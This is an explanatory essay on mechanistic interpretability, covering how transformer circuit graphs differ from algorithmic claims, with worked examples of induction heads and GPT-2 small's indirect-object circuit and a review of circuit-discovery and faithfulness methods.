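# From circuit graph to algorithm: how to show that a transformer implements a specific procedure

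## What a circuit graph shows and what an algorithm adds

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside trained neural networks. Training produces these computations by adjusting the network's weights, often billions of numbers, until its outputs are good. Researchers then try to work out what the weights do. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this task to turning a compiled program back into human-readable source code. Most of this work studies transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models.

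Researchers in this field often publish a circuit, the part of a model that produces one behaviour, drawn as a graph of connected components. A rarer and stronger result is an algorithm, which states the steps the model goes through precisely enough that someone could carry them out without the model. The boxes in a circuit graph may contain only names, not the instructions found in a flowchart, but the two diagrams look so similar that it is easy to mistake a circuit for an algorithm.

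### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. It first turns each token into a vector, called an embedding. This vector is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a running sum kept at each position in the text. Every layer reads from the sum with a linear projection, computes a result, and adds it back. The stream does no processing of its own, so Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel. What one layer writes stays available to every later layer unless a layer in between cancels it.

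An *attention head* moves information from one position to another. If $x_j$ is the residual vector at position $j$, the head adds to position $i$ the vector

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(x_i^T W_Q^T W_K\, x_j\right).$$

The $W$'s are learned matrices that matter only in pairs. The QK part, $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$, sets the attention weights $A_{ij}$, which determine where position $i$ reads. Softmax turns raw scores into positive weights that sum to one. In a language model, a position can read only itself and earlier positions. The OV part, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, sets what the head copies from the positions it reads. The two parts can be studied separately because, if we record a head's attention pattern and hold it fixed, the head's output is a linear function of what it reads.

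An *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) passes each position's vector separately through a layer of nonlinear units and adds the result back to the stream. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues left them out of the small models they analyzed, and call this a major weakness of their work.

A model's *computation graph* has a node for every component and an edge for every route from one component's output to another's input. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model into nodes. *APP* (2025), a paper on speeding up circuit search, notes that a node may be a whole head, an MLP, or only the query, key or value of a head. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn that single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, so the model's computation may be easier to describe using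 parts other than those the architecture supplies.

### Circuits, and the experiments behind them

A *circuit* is a subgraph of the computation graph that researchers consider responsible for a given behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) requires only that it contain a path from an input node to an output node. Beyond that, researchers judge how good a circuit is using evidence from interventions on the running model.

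*Ablation* replaces a component's output with something uninformative: zero, an average over many inputs, or the component's value on another input. If the behaviour collapses, the component mattered. Zero is the crudest choice because the rest of the network may never have received a zero there during training. The paper *reward-lens* (2026), on a software library for studying reward models, describes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction.

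*Activation patching* runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one that differs in some detail, copies one component's activation from one run into the other, and measures the change in output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the behaviour depends on that activation, while copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour.

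*Path patching* narrows this to one edge or path and holds the other paths fixed. Patching a node changes what every component downstream receives from it, which is the same, *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out, as patching every edge that leaves the node. Path patching changes what a single receiver gets. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the paper that traced how the model GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right one of two names, gives a recipe:

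1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, and store the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sending head set to its altered value and every other head frozen at its original value. Save what the receiving component would have computed.
3. Run the original prompt a last time with only the receiver set to that saved value, and compare the output with the model's normal one.

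The MLPs recompute in step 2, so a route from sender to receiver that passes through an MLP counts as part of the path.

Edges need this sort of test because the residual stream connects each component to every later one. A head in layer 5 has a route to every head in layer 9, so the order of the layers is no evidence that the later head uses the earlier head's output. *Implementational Mode*, a page on the Mechanistic Validity website, lists this mistake as the main risk in claims about circuit structure. The site proposes standards for circuit claims. Its framework pages list no author, and it is best treated as one proposal among several.

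### The comparison with a connectome

The same site likens a circuit graph to a connectome, neuroscientists' map of which neurons connect to which. A complete connectome shows which parts of a system can influence each other (*The Giant Hippocampus*, 2026), but not what each cell does with the signals it receives.

Researchers who build simulations from real connectomes face this gap. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) compares simulated brain circuits that have their real wiring with controls that do not. Performance depends jointly on the wiring, the physiology of the cells, the starting values and the amount of training, so a better score for the real wiring does not show that the wiring caused the improvement. In *FlyHack* (2026), a study of a connectome-constrained model of the fly's visual system, the circuits that satisfy the study's criterion differ between trained copies of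 the model. Someone studying a transformer has the advantage of being able to inspect every weight and activation, but a circuit graph alone leaves the same gap.

A small example makes it concrete. Take three nodes, A, B and C. Nodes A and B each read two input bits, $x$ and $y$. Node C reads A and B and gives the output. Here are two procedures on that wiring:

- Procedure 1: A computes "$x$ or $y$", B computes "not both $x$ and $y$", C computes "A and B".
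- Procedure 2: A computes "$x$ and not $y$", B computes "$y$ and not $x$", C computes "A or B".

| $x$ | $y$ | A, proc. 1 | B, proc. 1 | Output, proc. 1 | A, proc. 2 | B, proc. 2 | Output, proc. 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both procedures compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and no node does the same job in both. Path patching would draw identical arrows for them, since every edge changes the output on some input. (The wiring does not even fix the behaviour. Let C in procedure 2 compute "neither A nor B" and the output flips in every row.)

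Knowing whether an arrow exists is not enough to tell the procedures apart. To do that, we can run the network on $x=0, y=1$ and set A to the value it has on $x=0, y=0$. Under procedure 1, A falls from 1 to 0 and the output falls too. Under procedure 2, A was already 0, so the output stays at 1. This is ordinary activation patching, except that we first use each procedure to predict the result.

In trained networks the ambiguity can be far worse. Méloux and colleagues trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then enumerated its subgraphs. They found 85 that compute XOR perfectly on their own. For each one, they listed every logic gate consistent with each neuron's activations, which gave an average of 535.8 complete interpretations per circuit. The number is so high partly because neurons output real numbers rather than bits. A neuron whose activation grows with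 $x+y$ has three levels, and it can be read as "or" or as "and" depending on where one draws the line between 0 and 1. This was a toy network with no attention heads, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models might differ, but they add that someone would then have to show why the problem goes away.

### What an algorithmic claim has to supply

To turn a circuit graph into an algorithm, one has to specify what each component computes. Mechanistic Validity's *Algorithmic Mode*, which the site summarizes as "wiring + operations + sufficiency", requires the operation each step performs on its input, the output it produces, the flow of outputs between steps, and a demonstration that executing the steps on the claimed inputs gives the claimed outputs.

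A description of a circuit can easily fall short of that list. "This head attends to the previous token" identifies a location and a reading pattern, but it doesn't describe an operation because it leaves out what the head writes into the residual stream. The site's cautionary example is a loose retelling of the indirect-object circuit (the two-names circuit in GPT-2 small) in which one group of heads fires, then a second, then a third. Every transformer runs its layers in order, so that description could apply to any of them.

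Others divide the work at similar points. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) separates finding the subgraph from explaining its components. Sharkey and colleagues describe three steps: decomposing the network, forming hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and testing them. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, state the requirement as formal axioms.

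The neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that an information-processing system needs explanation at three levels. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) says that the computational level describes the system's goal as a desired transformation from inputs to outputs. The algorithmic level describes the series of steps that achieves this transformation, and the implementational level describes the physical or digital parts that carry out the steps. A circuit graph belongs to the implementational level, while "the model runs this algorithm" is a claim about the algorithmic level. Here "algorithm" means the procedure that the trained network carries out when it processes an input, although people who apply Marr's levels to machine learning have sometimes put the *training* algorithm at the middle level.

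Adding detail at the bottom level does not produce an account at the middle level. For any output of any network, there is a complete trace of the arithmetic that led to it, which *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls a straightforward explanation. The trace is true, and even counts as a formal proof that this input gives this output, but people learn little from reading it.

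The philosopher Carl Craver set a similar standard in his 2007 account of mechanisms. As *The Giant Hippocampus* summarises it, understanding a mechanism requires identifying its organised components and the operations they perform, not just cataloguing dependencies. *The Giant Hippocampus* also classes activation patching among methods that only map correlations. This is unfair, since patching intervenes on the model. A weaker criticism is still justified, because an intervention can establish that C depends on A without revealing what C does with A's signal.

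### A worked example: the induction head

Elhage and colleagues found a mechanism simple enough to serve as an example here, which they named the induction head, in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, write its rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the head predicts B when A appears again.

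As a circuit it has two nodes, a "previous-token head" in the first layer and the induction head proper in the second, with an edge from one to the other. Both also read the token embeddings, and the induction head writes to the logits. The graph contains no more than that. As a program, for a text whose latest token is at position *n*:

```
for each position j after the first:     # previous-token head
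    prev[j] = token[j-1]

matches = every j from 2 to n            # induction head, QK part
          where prev[j] == token[n]

for each j in matches:                   # induction head, OV part
    raise the logit of token[j]
```

Now run it on the five tokens "red fox ran past red".

| Position | Token | prev | Does prev equal the latest token, "red"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | none | no |
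| 2 | fox | red | yes |
| 3 | ran | fox | no |
| 4 | past | ran | no |
| 5 | red | past | no |

Position 2 is the only match. The induction head reads "fox" there and raises its logit for the sixth token. If there had been no match, the head would have attended to the first position and contributed nothing, as Elhage and colleagues observed in their models.

The trick is in the second column from the right. The induction head finds "fox" by matching on the token *before* it. In the weights this works as follows. Write $t_j$ for the token at position $j$ as a one-hot vector (all zeros except for a single 1), and $W_E$ for the embedding matrix. After the first layer, the residual stream at position $j$ contains roughly $W_E t_j + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} W_E t_{j-1}$, that is, the token itself plus a transformed copy of its predecessor. When the induction head at position $i$ scores position $j$,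 one term of the score is

$$t_i^T \left( W_E^T\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E \right) t_{j-1}.$$

If the matrix in brackets has large entries where the two tokens are the same, the score is high wherever the token before $j$ matches the current token. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the first head's output feeds into the second head's key.

The same two nodes and the same edge would also fit a different procedure. Suppose the second head always read one position back and copied whatever the first head had written there. The edge would then enter the second head through its value. On the example string, the pair would read position 4 and copy out "ran", the token two places back. Elhage and colleagues call such pairs "virtual attention heads". They report that these pairs matter little in the small model they studied, but suspect that they matter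 more in bigger ones. The two procedures look the same in a graph of whole heads but differ in a graph that splits each head into query, key and value.

Three tests support the induction reading. Elhage and colleagues measured from the weights how strongly each second-layer head reads the output of each first-layer head, and found substantial composition only through the key, and only with one first-layer head. They later corrected the diagram of these scores for a software bug. They also ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are no help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. Finally, they checked the eigenvalues of the heads' matrices, because a matrix that matches or copies tokens tends to have positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matching and copying. They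 do not regard that as proof, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logit of some of the tokens it supposedly copies.

The program is simpler than real heads. Olsson and colleagues report that heads show the defining behaviour to varying degrees, and that some in larger models complete near matches, such as a word and its translation, as well as exact ones. For those heads, an exact `==` is the wrong operation, and a similarity score would be closer. The paper also defines induction heads in larger models by behaviour alone, specifically whether they repeat random sequences, because MLPs make the weights much harder to analyse. A head can therefore be called an induction head before anyone has checked that it follows the steps above.

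### Writing the procedure down

Pseudocode like the program above is the most common form and the loosest, but it still requires the writer to specify details that a prose rule can omit. For example, "Expect whatever followed A last time" doesn't specify what happens if A has appeared three times with three different successors. In the program, all three get a boost.

A *causal model* gives each intermediate quantity a name and an equation. For the induction head, the variables could be $P_j$ for the token before position $j$, $M$ for the set of positions where $P_j$ equals the latest token, and $O$ for the token found there. The model comes with a map from the network's activations to the values of these variables. Méloux and colleagues call the map consistent if running part of the network and then translating the result into the variable's value gives the same answer as translating first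 and then applying the causal model's equation. The advantage of this form is that it predicts the effects of interventions. In the example, setting $P_2$ to "ran" and $P_4$ to "red" should change the answer from "fox" to "past".

*RASP* (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) is a small programming language that Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced in 2021, with operations that mirror a transformer's parts. `select` compares a value at every position with a value at every other and so builds an attention pattern, `aggregate` averages what the selected positions hold, and position-by-position arithmetic plays the role of the MLP. If each position may read only itself and earlier ones, the induction program takes two lines:

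```
prev  = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens)
guess = aggregate(select(prev, tokens, ==), tokens)
```

Each line of a RASP program is one attention head. Unlike pseudocode, the program therefore gives a rough estimate of how many layers and heads it needs, so a researcher can rule out programs that would not fit in the model. But the fact that a program fits is no evidence that the model learned it.

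### Two meanings of "sufficient"

Sufficiency, the last item in the site's shorthand, covers two different experiments.

A researcher tests *subgraph sufficiency* by keeping the circuit's weights, ablating everything outside it, and checking whether the behaviour survives. For the induction head, this means ablating every head except the two in the circuit and checking whether the model still continues "red fox ran past red" with "fox". To test *procedure sufficiency*, the researcher replaces the circuit's components with the operations stated in the algorithm. For example, the researcher replaces the previous-token head's output with the output of `prev` and checks whether the rest of the model behaves as before.

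A circuit can pass the subgraph test even if nobody knows what its nodes compute, because the test runs the model's own weights. Mechanistic Validity blurs the distinction between the circuit and the procedure. It asks for proof that "the claimed procedure" reproduces the behaviour, but then describes the test as running the minimal circuit with its complement ablated. That experiment runs the model's heads, not the claimed procedure, so it would give the same result even if the written description of those heads were wrong.

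Showing procedure sufficiency takes more than matching the model's outputs. Both XOR procedures in the table above match perfectly, but a network can be running at most one of them in those nodes. The stated operations therefore have to be substituted into the model piece by piece, with the remaining components still reading what the new pieces write. The description also has to be shorter than the weights and in terms a person can follow, because otherwise a copy of the model's own arithmetic would pass the test.

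Of the two, subgraph sufficiency is much easier to establish, partly because of its logical form. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), which works out how many experiments different claims about mechanism require, notes that "some circuit of at most *k* components suffices" is an existential claim, so one working example proves it, however the researcher found it. "No smaller circuit suffices" is a universal claim, and the number of experiments it requires is the sum of those needed to rule out each smaller circuit.

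## Finding the wiring and testing whether the subgraph is enough

One working subgraph is enough to prove that such a subgraph exists, so most of the work in circuit research goes into finding one. Researchers choose a task and some contrast inputs, decide how finely to divide the model, test the connections, discard those that make no difference, and run what remains with everything else ablated. The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, picks the right one of two names. This circuit is the most studied in any language model, and it has drawn heavy criticism in follow-up work.

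### Choosing the task and the contrast inputs

The task is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a good model continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the *logit difference*, the logit of the right name (the indirect object, Mary) minus the logit of the wrong one (the subject, John). Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's average logit difference was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

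Here the contrast inputs are sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". No name repeats, so nothing singles out an answer. Wang and colleagues replaced each ablated head's output with its average over these sentences, computed separately for each template so that the grammar would still line up. An average over the original sentences would have given the model a clue, because every one of them repeats a name.

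The contrast inputs also determine what falls outside the circuit. Both sets of sentences end with a name, so the averages still carry the information that a name comes next, and the circuit can omit the heads that supply this information without lowering its score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) treats this as a choice about the task itself. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that decides to output a name, while using averages suits one who wants only the mechanism that chooses between names.

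### Choosing the size of the nodes

The nodes in Wang and colleagues' circuit are attention heads at particular token positions. The circuit has 26 heads, and its nodes make up 1.1% of all head-position pairs. They left the MLPs running whenever they tested the circuit. Ablating any single MLP after the first did little harm, but ablating all of those together destroyed the model's ability to do the task. The 26 heads are therefore enough only when combined with the MLPs, a large component that nobody had examined.

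It also matters whether a head counts as one node or as three separate inputs (query, key and value). Two heads in this circuit help the right answer through the values of certain later heads and appear to hurt it through those later heads' keys. A graph of whole heads merges these effects into one arrow.

### Testing the edges

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, taking altered values from the contrast sentences. They began with the direct path from each head to the logits. Altering this path for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (9.6 is layer 9, head 6, counting from zero) sharply reduced the logit difference, while altering it for 10.7 and 11.10 increased the difference. They then looked for heads that affect the queries of the first three, and found 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Next they looked for heads that affect the values of those four, and so on back to the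 input.

Of the 108 heads in the layers before 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, only four turned out to have a large effect on the queries of those three heads, so layer order would not have helped in this search.

Attention patterns show only where a head reads. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 read mostly from the second "John", but the information they pass on includes the position of the *first* "John", which earlier heads had moved there. Anyone drawing arrows from attention patterns alone would miss that earlier step. They could also include an edge that doesn't matter, because a head can read from a position without any later head using what it writes. Even when two nodes both matter, the edge between them may not, as Miller and colleagues point out in criticising search methods that score nodes and then include every edge between the high scorers.

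The search ended with seven groups of heads.

| Group | Heads | Claimed role | What the experiments checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy "John" to the position after the first "John" | Where they read on random tokens; their effect on the Induction Heads' keys |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect that "John" has occurred before, and pass on where | Where they read; the effect of altering position information |
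| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | The same, by way of the induction mechanism | Matching and copying on random tokens, for 5.5 and 6.9; the effect of altering position information |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the Name Mover Heads away from "John" | What they write, by altering name and position information separately |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the name they read into the output | What they write, calculated from the weights |
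| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they read | What they write, calculated from the weights |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over if the Name Mover Heads fail | Where they read and which name they favour |

### Tested operations and role names

Wang and colleagues describe the procedure in three steps: find all the names so far, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that is left. They assign these steps to the Duplicate Token, S-Inhibition and Name Mover Heads respectively. The evidence is strongest for the last step and weakest for the first.

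For the output step, "Interpretability in the Wild" tested whether the three Name Mover Heads copy names. It took the residual stream at each name, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and then by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, and checked whether the same name was among the top five tokens. It was in over 95% of cases for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The heads copy names in general, and the test doesn't depend on the sentences used to find the heads.

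For the removal step they tested what the heads write, though not how they produce it. An S-Inhibition Head could tell the Name Movers to avoid a certain *name* or to avoid a certain *position*. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from sentences where only one kind of information had changed. The resulting logit difference is close to

$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,T,$$

where $P$ is 1 for the original position information and −1 for the reverse, and $T$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the original name, an unrelated name or the other name. The average error is 7% of the normal logit difference. So both kinds of information matter, and position matters more. Wang and colleagues could not say exactly how the heads encode position, or why the heads attend to the second "John" in the first place.

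The heads in the detection step have been named for their roles, but how they work is largely unexplained. The Duplicate Token Heads do read from earlier copies of a token, even in random text, but Wang and colleagues say they lacked the time to check in the weights that these heads match tokens or copy positions. The Induction Heads pass the usual tests on random tokens, yet here the later heads use their output as a pointer to the first "John", and nobody had worked out how an induction head produces a pointer. Altering the position information in the output of both groups had at least 88% of the effect of altering the S-Inhibition Heads. This establishes the route the information takes but not how the heads compute it. The wording of the step is also inaccurate, because these heads detect repeated *tokens* and nothing in the circuit checks whether a token is a name.

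### Pruning automatically

Path patching by hand is slow, so several methods now automate the search. They treat the model as a graph with every possible edge and try to delete most of those edges.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the full graph and visits the edges one at a time from the output back to the input. It replaces what the edge carries with the value from a contrast input. If the model's output barely moves, the edge goes for good. The usual measure of movement is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Writing $p_M$ for the full model's output distribution and $p_C$ for that of the circuit so far, ACDC deletes edge $e$ when

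$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_M \,\|\, p_{C \setminus e}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_M \,\|\, p_C) < \tau.$$

A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller and less accurate circuit. The result can also depend on the order in which ACDC visits the edges. If either of two edges is enough on its own, deleting the first has no effect, but the second then becomes necessary, so ACDC keeps whichever it visits last.

Attribution patching scores all the edges in a few passes through the model, instead of running the model once per edge. It estimates the effect of patching an edge by multiplying the change in what the edge carries by the gradient of the output measure at the receiving end. This estimate assumes that the output responds linearly, which it often does not. To address this, a variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the contrast input and the original.

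A third approach learns a mask, which gives each edge a number that sets how much of its original signal passes through. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers so that the masked model's output matches the full model's, with a penalty for every edge kept. The model's weights stay fixed.

The methods can find very different circuits. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) applied all three to indirect object identification and obtained circuits of 402 edges from ACDC, 6,498 from EAP-IG, and 256 to 268 from a learned mask. EAP-IG has the best average performance on one public benchmark, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that it did much worse than ACDC on a copying task in models above 160 million parameters. EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%.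 The researchers suspect that scoring edges independently, as EAP-IG does, produces sets of edges that do not connect to each other.

None of these methods outputs a description of what a node does, so an automatically discovered circuit starts without even role names like those above.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

With a candidate in hand, the researcher ablates everything else. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only circuit $C$ is intact, and $F(M)$ that of the full model. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria. The first, faithfulness, requires

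$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

to be small. Their circuit has a gap of 0.46 on a base of 3.56, so it recovers 87% of the logit difference.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits in parallel and gives the right answer if either one works. Each is perfectly faithful alone. Completeness rules this out by requiring the circuit and the model to stay alike under damage. For every set of nodes $K$ inside $C$,

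$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. In the example, take $K$ to be the one circuit we found. Removing it leaves our circuit with nothing, but the model still has its twin and carries on.

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small together, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They named the eight strongest of these Backup Name Mover Heads. Only four of the eight closely resemble Name Movers when nothing is ablated. Wang and colleagues guess that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that disables parts of the network at random, but they did not test this.

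Minimality guards against the opposite fault, padding. For every node $v$ in the circuit there should be some set $K$ of other nodes for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The set $K$ is there because of the backups. A backup head looks useless until the heads it stands in for are gone.

The circuit did well on minimality, with each head having an effect of at least 1% of the full logit difference for some choice of $K$. It did worse on completeness. Wang and colleagues couldn't check every subset of the 26 heads, so they tested a sample. Random subsets and whole groups gave small gaps, but searching for the most damaging subset one head at a time produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The worst subsets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious meaning. Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit of 13 heads,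 which left out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few marginal ones. It was about as faithful as the full circuit, so someone who measured only faithfulness would have had no reason to look for the other 13 heads.

### How the score depends on the test

The 87% figure depends on how it was measured. Miller and colleagues list six choices that go into such a test, including node size, whether to ablate nodes or edges, what to replace them with, and whether to ablate at every token position. They compared seven published studies and found that no two made the same choices.

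They then varied how the indirect-object circuit was tested. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes, which leaves connections between the surviving heads intact even when they aren't part of the circuit. Ablating edges instead gave much higher scores. With the circuit's own token positions, the closest match to the original claim, the median was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favours the right name more than the full model does. Replacing the averages with values from individual contrast sentences lowered the score, as did ablating at every position. Smaller details also affected the score, such as how many contrast sentences went into the average and which of the two names came first.

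The result also depends on the order of averaging. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then took the percentage. Taking a percentage for each sentence and averaging those gives substantially higher numbers. Some individual sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent, as one would expect when the model's own logit difference is near zero, so these outliers are weak evidence about the circuit. The spread in the middle of the distribution is harder to dismiss. The circuit matches the model on average partly because sentences where it overshoots offset sentences where it falls short.

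Whether an edge belongs to a circuit can depend on the ablation used to test it. Miller and colleagues show this with a model compiled by Tracr, which turns RASP programs into transformer weights, so the algorithm is known in advance. At each position, the model outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". One of its edges carries no useful information except the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing the edge's signal with the signal from another input therefore changes nothing, so under that test the edge is not part of the circuit. Replacing the signal with zero breaks the model, so under that test it is. When Miller and colleagues matched the reference circuit to the ablation used in the search, three automatic methods recovered it perfectly. An earlier study had marked these methods down for missing edges that the ablation they used could not detect.

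Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with statistical tests. Their equivalence test checks whether the circuit outperforms the full model between 40% and 60% of the time. Their independence test ablates the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's score is unrelated to the full model's. Their minimality test compares the effect of removing each edge in the circuit with the effect of removing an edge from a random path they added to the circuit.

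| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled by Tracr | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction, small model | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring completion, small model | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

(The docstring circuit predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.)

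Removing about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's edges, or about 50% of the greater-than circuit's, changed faithfulness little. This need not contradict Wang and colleagues' minimality result, because the tests differ. Wang and colleagues could ablate other heads first, while Shi and colleagues removed edges from the intact circuit, where a backup head's edges would appear unnecessary. Failing Shi and colleagues' equivalence or independence test is also more informative than passing it, because a circuit passes when the test detects no difference, and they did not measure how often their tests miss a real one.

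The indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random subgraphs containing 90% of the model's edges, so the failures do not mean that the circuits are arbitrary.

### Inputs on which the circuit fails

Averages hide the inputs where a circuit goes wrong, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the worst ones. They paired 1,000 task sentences with 1,000 contrast sentences and computed the KL divergence between model and circuit for all one million pairs. For the indirect-object circuit, the mean was 5.15 and the maximum 14.64. Many of the worst sentences involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in such contexts. The greater-than circuit matched the model more closely, giving the same top answer even in its ten worst cases.

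Part of this divergence comes from the set-up. The original data paired each sentence with a contrast sentence that differed only in the names, but uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also allowed the object and place to differ. This replaced whatever the rest of the model normally contributes about, say, a necklace with information about something else. Still, the three-step description implies that the object plays no part in choosing between two names, so changing it should do no harm.

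Zhang and colleagues took this further in September 2026 by looking at the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small picked the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 sentences. With averages as replacements, the manual circuit and three automatically discovered ones matched the model's answer on 97.3–99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. Because there are only two candidate names, the circuits gave the correct answer on the rest of the sentences the model got wrong. The manual circuit scored 0.956 on a normalised faithfulness measure but reproduced only 15.2% of the errors.

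Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that had equally narrow margins, because any small disturbance could flip such answers, and this might explain the gap between errors and correct answers. Matching the margins closed much of the gap on some other tasks, but for indirect objects a gap remained in every configuration.

They then searched for omitted heads that would bring the errors back. Adding 63 head-and-position pairs to the manual circuit raised its agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on fresh sentences, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind raised agreement on errors to at most 41.3%. Biasing the circuit towards the wrong name, by an amount that lost the same number of correct answers, raised it to 20.4%.

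In many of the 137 recovered errors, the traces show that information about the object changes what the S-Inhibition Heads pass on. Replacing the added heads' object information with that of the word "snack" restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. So the object influences the choice of name, as the romantic sentences had suggested. Another set of omitted heads, in the first layer, alters the representation of the correct name before the Name Mover Heads look it up, and so acts through their keys. Wang and colleagues had not traced those keys because they thought an early name was unlikely to carry much information about the task. That shortcut was sensible for explaining the 99% of sentences that GPT-2 small gets right, but it left out part of the explanation for the errors.

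### Different edges, interchangeable function

If a circuit depends on the test, it may also depend on the inputs used to find it. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this in June 2026 on a task where the rule never changes. The model reads five tokens and a target, then ten distractors, then the same five tokens again, and has to produce the target. All the tokens in a prompt come from one frequency band, from rare to very common in the training data. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits, with three independent runs for each combination of five Pythia models (open models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) and five input conditions (four frequency bands and a mixed control).

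The circuits looked specialised by token frequency. In all five models, two circuits from the same frequency band shared slightly more edges on average than two from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable. Circuits for rarer tokens were larger in the models with more than 70 million parameters. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer tokens reached 92.1% accuracy on common tokens, while those found on common tokens reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. A researcher who compared the graphs would probably have reported a separate mechanism for rare words.

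Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization. Their main test starts from the edges common to all five conditions, adds the edges unique to one band, and measures the gain in accuracy on every band. If the added edges did band-specific work, they should mainly help that band, but the gain on other bands was 81% as large in the smallest model and 93–97% as large in the others. The band-specific edges also achieved nothing alone, and only 1–2% of them appeared in all three runs. Circuits from repeated runs on the same band differed too, with only 21–27% of edges appearing in all three runs in the largest model, yet accuracy barely changed when a circuit was tested on another run's data.

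Two shared cores are easy to confuse. The first contains the edges found in all five conditions, and it recovers from 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model down to 14% in the largest. The second contains the edges found in at least three of the five, and it closes at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring all five to agree discards too many edges because ACDC picks different routes on different runs when several would work.

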